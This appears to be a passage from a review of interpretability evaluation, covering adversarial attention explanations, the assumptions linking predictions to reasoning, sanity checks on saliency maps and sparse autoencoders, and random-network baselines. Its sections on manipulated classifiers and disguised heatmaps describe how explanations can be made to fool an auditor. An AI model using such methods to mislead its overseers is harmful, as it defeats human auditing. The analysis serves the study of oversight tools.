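"Nearly fixed" means different things in different rows. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversary to match the base model's score on each text. Pruthi and colleagues compared accuracy, which can stay the same while individual predictions change. Two classifiers that are each right on 96.4% of texts can disagree on as many as 7.2% of them, if they are never wrong on the same text. On the 5,037 test biographies, that would be about 360 people with a different predicted occupation.

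Whether an alternative explanation passes also depends on the standard. The readers in the surgeon study accepted a heatmap that left out words the model almost certainly used, so it passed as plausible but would have failed a test of faithfulness.

### Four readings of the same result

When an explanation changes and the output doesn't, at least four things could be going on:

- The input contains redundant evidence, and either piece is enough for the prediction.
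- The component that the explanation describes makes no difference to the output.
- The retrained model computes its answers differently, and its new explanation is true of it.
- One of the explanations is false.

Several of these can hold at once. Redundant evidence, for instance, is often what allows a second model to compute its answers differently.

Redundancy is a property of the texts, so one can test for it without using the original model. One can do this by removing the words that an explanation highlights, training a new classifier on what remains, and measuring how well it does. The opponent in Yu and colleagues' rationale game is such a classifier. A good score means the remaining words would have been enough, but it doesn't show which words any particular model used.

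Giving a component arbitrary values in the trained model tests whether it matters. Jain and Wallace's search doesn't test this, because it selected weights that keep the prediction the same. Imposing uniform weights after training is a better test. It didn't hurt the performance of Tutek and Šnajder's three-layer LSTM on the news articles, but it made their one-layer model perform very poorly on Diabetes. If attention matters, arbitrary weights should sometimes change the output even when the evidence is redundant, because they should sometimes miss all the useful positions.

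An explanation that is true of a different model can look identical to one that is simply false. You can tell them apart by changing the highlighted part of the input, then a part that isn't highlighted, and checking how each change affects the output of the model the explanation is supposed to describe. If the output changes with the highlighted part and not with the rest, the explanation is true of that model.

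Judging an explanation still requires knowing what it is meant to show, though. The manipulated classifier that told men from women put almost no attention on pronouns. Its heatmap accurately records the weights on hidden states, but it is wrong if read as showing which words decided the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim from it as one of four ways explanations go wrong. The planted articles in the beer reviews led to the same problem.

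### Two words that always occur together

Imagine a hospital where every discharge summary for a diabetes patient contains both "insulin" and "glucose", and no other summary contains either word. Let x₁ be 1 if "insulin" is present and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for "glucose". Three models estimate the probability of diabetes:

- Model A: σ(4x₁ − 2)
- Model B: σ(4x₂ − 2)
- Model C: σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

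| Words in the summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Only "insulin" | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| Only "glucose" | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.500 |

Every real summary belongs in one of the top two rows, so the models agree on a test set of any size. A correct heatmap shades only "insulin" for model A and only "glucose" for model B. As weights, these heatmaps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The JSD between them is 0.693, and the TVD between the models' outputs is zero. B is therefore a perfect adversary for A by the measures of the 2019 dispute, even though both heatmaps are correct.

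Deleting "insulin" from a summary that has both words distinguishes the models. A's score drops to 0.119, B's doesn't change, and C's drops to 0.5. The same deletion would also reveal whether a developer had attached A's heatmap to model B.

This deletion creates a text unlike any in the data. With three short formulas we can still calculate the answer, but a trained network's response to such a text may be little more than extrapolation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes. The explanation must predict the effects of those changes within some tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs.

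Whether a heatmap is accurate depends on which changes are in the set. If we only allow changes that occur in real summaries, the two words always appear and disappear together. A's heatmap is then as accurate for model B as B's own, because both heatmaps imply a large drop when the two words are removed, and the score drops by 0.762 in both models. One of the heatmaps is false only if we also consider the effect of "insulin" alone.

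Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and built their own language model on these principles, hide tokens during training so that the model learns to handle missing words. In the hospital example, this training would probably change the model, not just reveal what it was doing. Model A would output 0.119 for a diabetes patient whenever "insulin" was hidden, and training would correct that by making the model respond to "glucose" as well.

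### The assumption behind the argument from adversaries

To infer from an adversary that attention is unfaithful, one needs what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: equal predictions mean equal reasoning, and equal reasoning means equal predictions. From this they derive a test, which a method fails if it explains two models differently although their decisions are the same. Written out, the argument goes:

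1. The base model and the adversary make the same predictions.
2. Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
3. So these two models reason in the same way.
4. Attention gives them different explanations.
5. So at least one of the explanations doesn't reflect the reasoning.

Wiegreffe and Pinter measured 1 and 4, at least approximately. The argument depends on 2; without it, we can conclude only that two different models have different explanations. In the hospital example, 1 and 4 hold for models A and B, but 5 is false because both heatmaps are correct, so 2 is false there. The exclusivity objection, that attention needn't be the only explanation, doesn't depend on any of this, since it concerns plausible explanations. But Wiegreffe and Pinter think a faithful explanation should be unique, which requires something like 2.

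A defender could reply that "the same predictions" should mean the same on every possible input, including summaries with only one of the words. A and B would then no longer count as a pair. This version of the assumption is much more reasonable. If two models compute exactly the same function, deleting a word has the same effect in both and their gradients are the same, so only one account of which words affect the output can be correct. But no adversary experiment comes close to showing that two models match on every input. The experiments compare predictions on a few thousand ordinary texts, and even there the predictions match only approximately.

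An explanation based on attention is also a claim about the inside of a model, and two models can differ inside even when their outputs match on every possible input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network in which two internal nodes each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals X. A network that has only the left node and outputs its value gives the same output for both possible inputs. But if X is 1 and we force the left node to 0, the network with one node outputs 0, and the network with two still outputs 1.

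The larger network also shows that testing nodes one at a time can make redundant nodes look irrelevant. When X is 1, switching off either node alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tried each in turn might conclude that neither matters. But switching off both changes the output, as does forcing either node to 1 when X is 0. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help in choosing between "it uses the left node" and "it uses the right node", because they are equally simple and, judged by the output alone, equally good.

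In Jacovi and Goldberg's classification, Jain and Wallace's search rests on a different assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The photos with altered heatmaps also depend on this assumption, which isn't safe either. For example, a model might rely on the word "insulin" in summaries of more than 1,000 words and on "glucose" in shorter ones. Adding one word to a summary of exactly 1,000 words would then leave the score unchanged but move the correct heatmap from "glucose" to "insulin".

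Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions as the ones researchers already work with, and leave others to judge their merit. But they say disproving methods by counterexample has become unproductive, because there will always be some input on which an explanation departs from what the model did. They would rather know for which tasks, or for which regions of the input, a method is faithful enough to use.

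### What an auditor can't see

The best argument for taking adversaries seriously doesn't need the model assumption. Suppose an auditor receives only a classifier's scores on ordinary summaries and heatmaps that shade "insulin". The auditor would receive the same scores and heatmaps from model A with honest heatmaps as from model B with heatmaps made to look like A's. If the auditor thought the two equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely afterwards, however many summaries the auditor sees.

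An explanation may be true, but an auditor can't know that from the explanation and the outputs alone. Something else has to connect the explanation to the computation, such as trust in the developer or access to the parameters. This part of Jain and Wallace's argument still holds, and Pruthi and colleagues' surgeon classifier shows that the problem isn't only theoretical.

The problem can arise without anyone cheating. Madsen and colleagues point out that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same input, and that any actions people base on those explanations will be contradictory too. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour, and they cite work in which different random seeds led to different internal mechanisms.

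This case is limited because the auditor's position is unusually weak. Deleting "insulin" from one summary would separate the honest model from the disguised one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that if some explanation answers every question about a model correctly, asking more questions can shrink but not enlarge the set of explanations that do so. Where several remain, it recommends reporting all of them. It also notes that in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which questions will separate the candidates.

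### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of test ruins the model and checks whether the explanation stays the same, whereas the adversary experiments preserve the output and change the explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmap explanations of image classifiers in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images, though such networks can only guess on new images.

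When the weights became random, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original dropped to zero almost immediately.

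The edge detector also shows a weakness in testing explanations only with adversaries. Jacovi and Goldberg mention, as a theoretical possibility, that a method could count as faithful if every model with the same decisions received the same explanations. An edge detector meets that condition because it gives every model the same explanation for a given image. A good method's explanations have to change when, and only when, the model's reasoning changes, and experiments that hold only the output fixed can't check either half of that requirement.

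A random-weight test can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map looked different for a random network. It may have failed before partly because a photo with one main object has few other edges to highlight.

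### Random language models with readable features

Researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for studying language models. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Another language model writes a short description of the texts in which each feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of SAE features score higher when the underlying model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they gave it to a Llama model along with examples in which certain tokens were marked, and had the model classify the markings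 as right or wrong.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but they were further apart for small models. A control that used fresh random noise as the embedding for every occurrence of a token scored close to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network, a token still has the same embedding each time it occurs, so a feature can respond only to the word "the", and "active on the word 'the'" is then a true and easily tested description. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to more tokens, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. So the descriptions of random networks can be true, but they aren't evidence of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues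 don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One version froze the dictionary vectors at their random starting values, and another froze the part that decides when a feature is active. A third let the vectors move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. The paper reports averages for both the restricted SAEs and ordinary ones.

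| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs may be less random than they sound. The reconstruction figure seems to belong to the third version, whose vectors can still move a good deal while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model, have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A vector that keeps its 0.8 can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training moves it towards. So the similar scores don't prove that learned directions are worthless, but they do show that an SAE can score highly when its directions have moved only part of the way.

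Their experiment with artificial activations is harder to dismiss, because the true features were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. As with the NLAs, an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still describe them incorrectly.

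### How much a trained network adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they had looked. The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of many random networks. If B random networks are available,

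p = (1 + the number that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The paper applies this to probes like the ones Dingeto used. On 1,000 film reviews, probes predicted sentiment from every layer of BERT far better than chance. But the trained network did not do significantly better than the 100 random copies at any layer. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the copies did as well as the trained network at each layer. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it, so these results don't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment.

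For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third test checked whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, by predicting latitude and longitude from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly better. The comparison with the random copies shows that most of the 45% was already in the embeddings, whereas a comparison with guessing would make all of it look like geographical knowledge computed by the layers.

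### When the score is at fault

An explanation can also change while its own score stays the same, in which case the score may be the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by corrupting the labels that mark which inputs contain a concept, rather than by using random networks. They either deleted half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow, or added extra ones, which makes it too broad, and a useful score should fall in both cases.

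A neuron that activates for pets might be tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common way to check a description of the neuron is to show people the pictures that activate it most and ask whether the description fits. "Pet" and "animal" both fit the two dogs and the cat, so both get a perfect score. Another check measures what share of the pictures matching the description activate the neuron, which gives a perfect score to "pet" but also to "dog". Dividing the number of pictures that both match the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

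Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 scores, and only five passed both tests, including this last one and the ordinary correlation coefficient. The popular check that uses the pictures that activate a neuron most failed. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, and the scores measure only whether a description matches when a neuron is active. Finding out whether the rest of the network uses that neuron requires an intervention.
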